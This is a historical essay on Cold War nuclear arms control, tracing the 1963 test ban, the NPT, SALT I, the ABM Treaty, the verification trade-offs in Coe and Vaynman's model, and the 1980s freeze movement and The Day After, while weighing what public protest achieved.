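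Cousins told Kennedy to make a speech offering the Russian people an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft for Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He said that total war made no sense, promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and announced new talks in Moscow. The Soviet government broadcast a full translation and let its newspapers print the text, according to the JFK Library. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

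Glenn Seaborg thought the April meeting had "helped to make history", and Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger believed that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech. Pietrobon (2016), in *Peacemaker in the Cold War*, treats Cousins as an early practitioner of "Track-II" diplomacy, in which private citizens try to influence governments. But Wittner's account of what Khrushchev said relies on Cousins's 1972 memoir. Kennedy and Macmillan were also writing to Khrushchev that spring, and the three had agreed on high-level talks before the speech. Cousins improved Khrushchev's opinion of Kennedy but did not change Khrushchev's position on inspections. In March Khrushchev had told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" to his offer, and he never increased it.

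Cousins's success is also weak evidence for the power of mass protest. Kennedy needed a messenger whom Khrushchev would trust, and a well-connected editor could have filled that role without any marches. Wittner answers that Cousins had more influence because he led a movement. That is probably true, but we can't say how much influence the movement added.

On 2 July, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests. Averell Harriman, a veteran American diplomat, and Lord Hailsham, a British minister, met him in Moscow on 15 July. When they raised a full ban, he withdrew even his offer of three inspections and compared a promise that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to leave the bacon alone. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet alliance, but according to the Office of the Historian, Harriman soon reported that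 Khrushchev would agree to a test ban without one. The negotiators finished the text on 25 July.

### What changed Khrushchev's mind

The Cuban crisis had made both leaders want an agreement, as their letters show. But the New York talks failed three months later, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring 1963. Relief after Cuba helps explain why they kept trying, but not why they settled on this treaty.

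Khrushchev's quarrel with China fits the dates better. Chinese leaders had been accusing him of giving in to the West, and Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for bitter talks in the same weeks as Harriman. The British ambassador in Washington had predicted in June that the test ban would depend on those talks. Once they went badly, Khrushchev had less reason to avoid offending China. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only country "refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would be a way to call China to account when it tested its first bomb.

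Khrushchev's motive of embarrassing China depended on the fear of fallout. A test ban could embarrass China only because people in Asia and Africa hated the tests.

The Americans hoped that Khrushchev was frightened of the Chinese bomb itself. American intelligence expected China to test in 1963 or 1964, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). In June 1963 officials in Washington even discussed an "accidental" bombing of the Chinese plants, perhaps arranged with Moscow, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union might act jointly with the United States against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that having the bomb would make the Chinese "more restrained", and urged the United States to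 leave Taiwan and recognise the government in Beijing. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, found that American officials then looked into military action without him.

He may have been hiding his concern. An American assessment published by the National Security Archive suggested that, if his calm was genuine, he probably thought a serious Chinese missile force was still far off. Either way, there is stronger evidence that he wanted to shame China than that he expected a treaty to disarm it.

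West Germany worried him more openly. One American official called a German bomb "virtually a Soviet obsession", and Moscow objected strongly to an American plan for a nuclear fleet that West Germans would help to run. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the two superpowers were reaching a wider settlement over Europe in 1963, and that the test ban mattered to that settlement because West Germany would sign it and so remain without nuclear weapons. This explains why Moscow valued a treaty that hardly touched American forces. It explains the timing less well, since Soviet diplomats had been making the argument about new nuclear countries since the mid-1950s. The treaty also didn't stop the United States from sharing weapons it had already tested.

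Money played some part. Harriman reported to Washington, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, that Khrushchev opened the July talks by complaining about the burden of military spending. The CIA thought he hoped to cut defence costs by easing tension in Europe. But a treaty that pushed tests underground, where they cost more, would save little on its own.

Khrushchev's dislike of inspectors explains the terms of the treaty better than anything else. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also had reason to suspect spying, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to put "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. Without inspectors, a ban could cover only the tests that each country could detect for itself. American sensors, for example, had picked up the Soviet explosion of 1 September 1961 almost at once.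 But ease of detection can't explain why the treaty came in 1963, because both sides had known since 1958 that they could detect such tests easily.

When Khrushchev refused the same bargain in August 1962, his forces were starting a large series of tests and his missiles were on their way to Cuba. By July 1963 he had the results of those tests, had withdrawn the missiles, was quarrelling openly with China and had failed to get a full ban on his own terms. None of these changes was obviously enough by itself to change his mind, and nobody has found a Soviet record showing which mattered most.

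### What Kennedy wanted

Kennedy talked about the spread of nuclear weapons more than about fallout. In March 1963 he told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and called this the greatest danger he could imagine. His experts were less sure that a treaty would prevent the spread. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency advised in February that a test ban would not be a significant obstacle to it, though it might make other measures easier. Some advisers knew that a country could develop a bomb by testing underground, but thought a partial ban was "worth a try".

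The Americans also expected to stay ahead. In July 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that a ban on atmospheric tests would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. A year later he tried to reassure Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, by telling him that the treaty would leave the United States with technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". Kennedy told his National Security Council on 9 July 1963 that the ban was to America's advantage and treated the matter as settled.

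People who worked for Kennedy gave the campaigners much more credit. Seaborg attributed the treaty to "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought that SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Linus Pauling had done the most to push the president towards it. Both men worked closely with Kennedy, but Wiesner was recalling events from years before, and neither remark shows whether Kennedy would have signed without the protests.

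The treaty's text gives the campaigners' case some support. It forbids any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that sets it off, which fits a concern with fallout. The negotiators also dropped an article on peaceful explosions, such as those used to dig canals, because Khrushchev thought world opinion would not understand it. The withdrawal clause had a different purpose. The Americans wanted to be able to leave the treaty if China tested, but the Russians refused to mention nuclear explosions, so the two sides settled on "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject.

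The treaty is best known for banning tests in the atmosphere while allowing them underground, but we can't learn much from that distinction about whether fear of fallout produced the ban. Atmospheric tests contaminated milk, and they were also the tests that detectors could catch from abroad, partly by collecting the same debris. A government would have drawn the line in the same place whether it cared only about fallout or only about verification.

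Fear of fallout was probably necessary for this treaty. Without it, Eisenhower would have had little reason to stop testing in 1958, resuming tests would have hurt Kennedy less politically, and Khrushchev could not have used a test ban against China. But the fear was at least as strong in 1959 and 1960, when the talks produced no treaty, so fear alone can't explain the agreement of July 1963.

### The Senate's price

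A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and Kennedy doubted he could get it. According to the Cambridge thesis *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, he told aides that approval would be "almost in the nature of a miracle". Teller and many conservative Republicans campaigned against the treaty. To win over the public and the senators, the White House set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely organised. The thesis argues that this campaign itself made coexistence with the Soviet Union popular. If so, public opinion was partly following Kennedy that summer, though years of campaigning had prepared people to listen.

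The Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. They agreed to support it on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of other countries. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963, partly because Kennedy had promised more underground tests. Keeping ships, aircraft and test sites ready for atmospheric testing cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the readiness programme in 1993.

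### What the treaty changed

The table uses the usual published counts, rounded. The Soviet figures are outside estimates, especially those for warheads.

| | Up to 1963 | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| American tests | About 330, roughly two thirds of them above ground or under water | About 700, all underground |
| Soviet tests | About 220, nearly all above ground or under water | About 490, all underground |
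| American warheads | About 28,000 in 1963 | About 31,000 at the peak in 1967 |
| Soviet warheads | About 4,000 in 1963 | About 40,000 at the peak in 1986 |

The treaty was a large success for people who feared fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign. By Burr and Montford's count, France conducted 50 more atmospheric tests over the South Pacific, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980. Even so, far less new fallout entered the atmosphere than in the years around 1960.

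The arms race continued underground. Boyer (1984) notes in *From Activism to Apathy* that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five before. The comparison is a little unfair because the moratorium covered almost three of the earlier years, but the totals in the table support the same conclusion. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". The second judgement is harsher than the evidence allows, since nobody knows how many weapons the two countries would have built without the treaty.

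### How the public lost interest

In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 delegates in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines printed far fewer articles about nuclear weapons, and novelists and film-makers mostly moved on to other subjects. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the change within months of the Senate vote.

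The poll asked about war, so it measures concern about fallout only indirectly. By 1965, other problems, including civil rights and Vietnam, were also competing for people's attention. But the campaigners' own organisations shrank at the same time, which suggests that the fall was not just a result of what the poll asked.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, thought that people facing a nuclear threat deaden their feelings to go on with their lives. Boyer finds this idea of "psychic numbing" useful but incomplete, since it can't explain why Americans were so active in 1960 but so quiet in 1965. He points instead to what changed between those years. The treaty and the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis made war look less likely, a view he concedes was partly reasonable. Underground tests gave television nothing to show and didn't contaminate milk.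 Officials also promoted the benefits of nuclear power, while specialists discussed strategy in terms that few citizens could follow.

In 1970, two sociologists in Missouri tried to restore the lost sense of danger by showing students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The students were more opposed to nuclear war when the researchers tested them right after the film, but Boyer wonders whether the effect lasted any longer than a driver's caution after passing a bad accident.

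The fall in concern is some of the better evidence of what people had been protesting against. Many campaigners wanted to end the arms race and saw a test ban as a first step, but most of their supporters stopped pressing once the fallout stopped, even though the number of weapons was still growing. Wittner, who gives the movement more credit than most historians do, accepts in an article for Foreign Policy In Focus that pressure on governments declined when fallout was no longer a major public concern.

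He argues that the treaty was still a turning point, because it showed that rivals could agree and led to the later limits on nuclear weapons. The US State Department similarly calls it an important precedent, while conceding that it had little practical effect on weapons development, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The governments gained experience of negotiating and keeping an agreement, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. That sequence doesn't prove that the first treaty caused the second, since the same thaw in relations and worry about more countries getting nuclear weapons could have produced both. By ending their atmospheric tests, which produced the fallout voters feared, the three governments also removed much of the pressure to ban underground tests.

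### The long route to a full ban

Governments took another 33 years to agree on a ban that covered underground tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. France stopped testing in the air the same year, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. Like the United States and the Soviet Union after 1963, it responded to pressure by moving its tests underground, and it continued them in the Pacific.

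The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for new warhead designs. Kazakhstan closed the main Soviet test site in August 1991, after two years of protest by people who lived nearby. Moscow announced a moratorium on testing that October, and Congress imposed one on American tests in 1992. Negotiations for a comprehensive test ban treaty began in Geneva in 1994.

In June 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more underground tests at Mururoa Atoll. People in many countries boycotted French wine, Greenpeace sent ships, and rioters in Tahiti set fire to part of the airport after the first explosion in September. France stopped in January 1996, after six tests, and then closed its Pacific site.

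The protests may have shortened the test series, and they probably made it harder for France to argue for exceptions in the treaty. In August 1995 the French government backed a ban on explosions of every size, and the United States did so a day later. But the protests can't be the reason France gave up testing, because Chirac had promised to sign a comprehensive treaty, after collecting a last set of data, in the same announcement that started them.

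India blocked agreement in Geneva on a comprehensive test ban, objecting that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The five established nuclear powers signed, but India did not. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan did the same within weeks.

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Critics argued, as Teller had in the 1960s, that nobody could be sure of detecting a small secret test. Detection had improved greatly since the 1960s, and in 2003 Burr and Montford wrote that monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton.

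## Why did major treaties come when the public was quiet?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 came after most Americans had stopped naming nuclear war as the country's main problem. No movement as large as the campaign against fallout demanded any of the three, and the superpowers had their own reasons to negotiate.

### Keeping other countries from the bomb

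China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build their own, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The State Department presented a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as a natural successor to the 1963 test ban and another step in easing the Cold War. Hunt argues in *The Nuclear Club* (2022) that American and Soviet leaders in fact shared a strong interest in stopping the spread, because any new nuclear power might start a war that drew them in and would be harder for them to control.

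Moscow still worried most about West Germany, and it would not sign while Washington was considering the shared NATO nuclear fleet. Lyndon Johnson let the fleet plan lapse, and the two governments then agreed on wording that barred nuclear powers from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control of them. The wording did not affect the American warheads already in Europe, which stayed under American control. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats the settlement of this dispute, between 1964 and 1966, as a separate case of cooperation.

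Countries without the bomb also had to agree to the treaty. They promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also promised them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. France and China, the other two nuclear powers of the time, did not join until 1992.

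America's allies found the treaty easier to accept because the United States had promised to defend them. The Wilson Center's *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966-1968* summarises a talk in which Hunt called Soviet cooperation necessary but insufficient. He thought the treaty also depended on American alliances in Europe and East Asia, and on security arrangements under the United Nations in newly independent regions.

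Inspection was the hardest part to settle, even though the nuclear powers were exempt from it. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The superpowers left the article on inspection blank in their joint draft of August 1967 and did not fill it in until the following January. In the meantime, Johnson offered to open American civil plants to the same inspectors.

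The treaty took effect in March 1970. The National Security Archive counts five more countries that have built nuclear weapons since 1968: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later gave its weapons up. That is far fewer than 15, but some of the 15 might have decided against the bomb even without a treaty.

### Parity and satellites

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number and characteristics of American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have preserved the American lead. The Soviet government refused and spent the rest of the decade building missiles, while the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967.

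On the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon discuss limits on their missiles. In an ABC broadcast that evening, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, Downs (1968) linked both steps to growing Soviet strength, arguing that Soviet generals would not have approved either from a position of weakness. This was a reporter's inference, but it fits the refusal of 1964. The talks began in November 1969, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had delayed them for a year.

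SALT I froze missile launchers for five years. The table gives its ceilings, together with rounded estimates for the weapons it left out.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Long-range bombers (no limit) | About 450 | About 150 |
| Long-range warheads and bombs (no limit) | About 5,700 | About 2,500 |

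The Soviet Union was allowed more launchers, while the United States kept its lead in bombers and warheads. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target, so the United States gave up little by limiting launchers. Senator Henry Jackson still thought the terms unfair, and Congress asked that any later treaty give both sides equal numbers.

Neither government allowed inspectors, but American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and Soviet satellites soon did the same over the United States. In 1967 President Johnson told an audience in Nashville that space photography had shown earlier American guesses about Soviet missiles to be far too high, and that the United States had been building things it did not need.

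Both 1972 agreements relied on "national technical means of verification", a phrase that let the governments avoid mentioning spy satellites, which were still officially secret. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the negotiators also had the advantage of needing only two countries to agree.

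Satellites also help explain why SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads. Their cameras could find missile silos, which are large and take many months to dig, but couldn't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The Americans also wanted to keep their lead in multiple warheads, though, so we can't tell from the agreement's text alone how much the difficulty of checking mattered.

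### Why monitoring is hard to agree on

If a country worries that its rival will cheat, it can ask to send inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments seldom agree to inspections, even though arms races are expensive, because inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base, and may discover that the country is weaker than it pretends. In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave this second reason for refusing inspectors.

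Coe and Vaynman express the problem as a model of two countries, one of which might secretly arm. Without inspectors, an agreement can hold only if

*chance of exposure × value of the agreement ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating*.

The chance of exposure is λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that a secret programme produces its weapon in a given period, after which everyone knows about it, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. The value of the agreement is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or a war.

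Better satellites can change the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, the agreement is worth 10, the new weapon would be worth 30 to the cheater, and trying to build it costs 1. Ignoring the model's small discount on future gains, the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. If τ is 0.3, the chance of exposure is 0.44, so the cheater's expected loss is only 4.4 and the agreement fails. If better satellites raise τ to 0.8, the expected loss rises to 8.4 and the agreement can hold.

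Inspectors also raise τ, but they weaken the inspected country in any later war or arms race. If they weaken it enough, the other side may do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. When the trade-off is severe, no amount of inspection satisfies both governments.

They find the same pattern between the world wars. The naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily watch the shipyards. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers. British ministers refused inspections because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies Britain had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

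Coe and Vaynman argue that the 1964 freeze failed and SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved in between. The timing fits equally well with the Soviet Union reaching nuclear parity with the United States. American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites in 1964, though less thoroughly than later, and the Soviet Union had good reason to refuse even a verifiable freeze while it was behind. Satellites probably made SALT I possible, and parity gave the Soviet Union a reason to want it.

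By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered missiles that moved on vehicles, so satellites could lose track of them. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. Negotiators eventually agreed on narrower ones, including a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to see inspection as less dangerous, partly because they had decided that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence. This complicates the theory, because it suggests that how severe the trade-off looks can depend on who is judging it.

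Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that technology that makes compliance easier to check may also gather more military secrets, which can make a government less willing to allow it.

### An argument against defence

In the late 1950s some American strategists began to argue that missile defences, which most people naturally want, could make both sides less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. That defence would make little difference against a full attack. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 enemy missiles on the ground, the defence could stop the remaining 100. The other side would see this danger and build more missiles, which would usually cost less than the extra interceptors needed to stop them.

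Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with turning such ideas into a practice that both superpowers shared. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on experts' theories about how such a war might start. Adler traces the ideas from these experts to the American officials who adopted them, and then to Moscow.

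The community formed around Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which argued that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely without giving up deterrence. Several members or their close associates joined Kennedy's administration, including his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

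The experts reached Soviet scientists through Pugwash, a conference series that grew out of the Russell-Einstein manifesto, and through smaller private meetings. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper arguing that missile defence would speed up the arms race. The Soviet participants were sceptical. Their government was building a missile defence around Moscow and saw nothing wrong with protecting its citizens.

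Three years later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still held that view. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Robert McNamara urged him to accept limits on missile defence. As McNamara remembered it, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. The next month Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet bomb designer, wrote to a senior party official recommending that Moscow accept a moratorium on missile defence. The authorities would not let Sakharov publish an article on the subject.

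In June 1968 the Soviet government agreed to discuss defences along with offensive missiles, and its negotiators were ready to limit defences strictly soon after the talks opened. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors at each, too few to protect the whole country. Its preamble called such limits "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Experts had been making nearly the same argument for a decade. This is good evidence for Adler's account, because governments that shared only an interest in saving money would not have needed that argument.

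The evidence that Pugwash changed minds in Moscow is weaker. Between 1964 and 1969 Soviet engineers also discovered how badly their own system worked, and built only about half the launchers they had planned around Moscow. Meanwhile, the United States had begun its own defence, with better technology. Soviet leaders may have been convinced by the American theory, or they may have wanted to stop a contest they expected to lose. Sakharov's letter shows that a Soviet weapons scientist who did not travel to meetings like Pugwash knew the argument, though he could have worked much of it out himself.

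### What the experts wanted

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, doubts that these experts were united or independent. They began with different theories, according to *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, CISAC's summary of his Stanford talk. Most strategists used "stability" to mean a balance in which neither side would gain by attacking. Wiesner, trained as a control engineer, wanted a comprehensive system that would keep correcting the arms race as it developed.

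They also disagreed later about missile defence. Donald Brennan, who had edited one of the founding books on arms control, supported it and mocked the alternative, mutual assured destruction, by pointing out that its initials spelled MAD.

Wilson goes further in *Strange stability* (2025). He told the Harvard Gazette (*Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, 2025) that strategists had recommended protecting retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability to justify it. Later they applied the theory inconsistently, often to defend policies they preferred for other reasons. Many also worked for weapons contractors or military laboratories, which he thinks is why they kept recommending more research and spent so much effort arguing that disarmament was unrealistic.

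In March 1968, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published a famous article in *Scientific American* criticising the planned American missile defence. According to *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a reader's account of Wilson's book, the two physicists had submitted a draft supporting the system, and the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. Both men were consulting for weapons makers at the time. Matias is a technology researcher rather than a historian, and his version is second-hand.

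An expert who takes contractors' money may still be right, and opposing a weapon seems likely to hurt the companies that build it. Wilson argues that contractors can still benefit under a doctrine he calls "development without deployment", because their contracts continue if the government keeps researching a weapon that it never builds in large numbers. The ABM Treaty partly supports his explanation, since it strictly limited how many interceptors each country could deploy but allowed both to keep developing and testing defences based at fixed sites on land.

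If Wilson is right about the order of events, the theory of stability explains less than Adler thought, because officials already wanted some of the policies it recommended. The experts may still have had influence because they spoke for powerful laboratories, with the theory serving as their public argument.

The decision to deploy missiles with multiple warheads is a good test of arms control experts' influence, because their advice conflicted with what the Pentagon wanted. One such missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives both sides more reason to strike first in a crisis. Many of the experts wanted to ban these missiles, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend deployment. The United States began deploying them two months later, and SALT I did not limit them.

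National advantage can explain the ABM Treaty too. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the treaty's supporters presented it as serving disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. People who wanted limits on missile defence for different reasons could therefore all support it.

### The protests of 1969

Many people objected to having missile defences near their homes, so the public was not entirely quiet. In September 1967, McNamara announced a small missile defence against China in the same speech in which he explained why a large one would feed the arms race. The Army planned to put several of the system's sites near large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and the interceptors would carry nuclear warheads.

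Physicists near Chicago began warning their neighbours in late 1968. In January 1969 more than a thousand people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, where Army officers tried to justify a site planned nearby. Residents feared an accident, falling house prices and becoming a target. *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson, 2014) found that arms control experts joined these rallies and criticised the system before Congress while also using their White House contacts.

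The new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted work on the sites in February. In March Richard Nixon replaced the plan with one that mainly protected missile fields in thinly populated states. He argued that a full defence of the cities was impossible and might look to Soviet leaders like preparation for an attack, which was close to the experts' own argument. But his plan also moved the sites away from the protesters. In August an amendment to block the new system failed in the Senate on a tied vote.

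The national public was much less engaged. In Gallup polling that spring, only about 40 percent of Americans had an opinion on the system, and more of those supported it than opposed it. Public anger over Vietnam had also made senators more willing to challenge the Pentagon, so fear of nuclear weapons alone cannot explain the close vote.

The local protests probably helped produce the ABM Treaty, though few of the residents had asked for an agreement with Moscow. The protests made it politically difficult to defend American cities, so Nixon had less to give up by agreeing to limit missile defences. But his officials said they needed the remaining programme to bargain with, and in their view the protests also weakened the American position. Like fallout, the interceptors brought a nuclear danger into people's neighbourhoods in peacetime, and people responded more strongly to that danger than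 to the thousands of missiles in distant silos.

### Agreement without alarm

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I are strong evidence that governments can agree to limit nuclear weapons even when their own people are not frightened. The superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted few new nuclear rivals. They agreed to freeze missile numbers in SALT I because neither could expect a lasting lead and satellites let them check the freeze without inspectors. The ABM Treaty is a mixed case, because public protest had already weakened the American missile-defence programme.

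Earlier public alarm may still have contributed indirectly, through the experience of the test ban and through Pugwash, whose founding manifesto cited the *Lucky Dragon*.

The agreements also required little of the two superpowers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted other countries, and its promise to negotiate disarmament had no deadline. SALT I did not make either side give up any warheads. By 1980 the number of American long-range warheads had grown by more than half, and the Soviet number had more than doubled.

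## What did the protests and films of the 1980s change?

The calm that followed the test ban had ended by 1980. In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set equal limits on both sides' long-range missiles and bombers. But Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, promising to rebuild American forces. One of his defence officials, Thomas K. Jones, said that people could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and earth: "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it."

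### The freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote a short appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand the idea without knowing how many warheads fit on a missile. Supporters argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial one, because any new missile would be a violation. Critics answered that satellites could not detect production inside a warhead factory.

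Volunteers put the proposal to voters and legislators.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 of 62, including 30 that also voted for Reagan |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Failed, 202 to 204 |
| September and November 1982 | Voters in ten states | Passed in nine; Arizona refused |
| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |
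| October 1983 | Senate | Set aside, 58 to 40 |

The House's 1983 freeze resolution was not binding, and amendments would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Three weeks later the House released money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Many members evidently thought they could vote for both.

On 12 June 1982 the movement held a rally in New York. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) puts the crowd at more than a million, and *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) at hundreds of thousands. Either figure makes it one of the largest protests in American history.

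Polls that year found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, but a similar share doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Americans had given Gallup similar answers about test bans in the 1950s. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, found that 77 percent favoured a mutual freeze, with little difference between men and women or rich and poor. Most people did not favour a freeze by the United States alone. In one local survey in Pittsburgh, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and few Americans expected to survive one. Yet they seldom worried about nuclear war, and Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who knows her odds and goes on with her life. Most never wrote a letter, signed a petition or joined a group.

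Candidates still thought the freeze could win votes. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* showed an advertisement in which Doug Jewett, a Republican running for the Senate in Washington State, attacked Henry Jackson for opposing the freeze. Jackson won easily. Two years later Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan. Voters who agreed with the movement often chose candidates for other reasons.

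White House officials still took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from October 1983, later told the historian Lawrence Wittner that officials had seen it as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election.

### New missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile, more accurate and carried three warheads. West European leaders worried that the United States had nothing comparable on the continent. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles starting in 1983, while offering to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons. The American missiles included 108 Pershing IIs in West Germany, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. The rest were slower cruise missiles to be based in five countries.

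People living near the planned bases thought the missiles made them targets. Around 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and women set up a protest camp at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England that was to receive cruise missiles. The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* records massive demonstrations in Britain and elsewhere in Europe in the autumn of 1983, as the first deployments approached. The one in The Hague drew about half a million people.

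The protesters did not stop the missiles. Helmut Kohl in West Germany and Margaret Thatcher in Britain both won elections in 1983 while supporting them. The first cruise missiles reached Greenham in mid-November, and the West German parliament approved the Pershings on 22 November. The Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in Geneva the next day. The protests came close to winning only in the Netherlands, where the government delayed its decision so long that its 48 missiles never arrived.

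### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, two days before the West German vote, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about how people in Kansas and Missouri experience a nuclear war. According to Overpeck, about 100 million people watched it, making it the most-watched television film up to that time.

Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had the idea for the film after seeing another about an accident at a nuclear power plant. He wanted to show ordinary families rather than presidents and war rooms. The Arms Control Association's *The Day After* traces part of the story to an appendix about Charlottesville, Virginia, in a study of nuclear war for Congress. The film-makers did without the Defense Department's help because the department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, but they also cut a reference to the Pershing missiles. Stoddard called the film apolitical,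 but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar."

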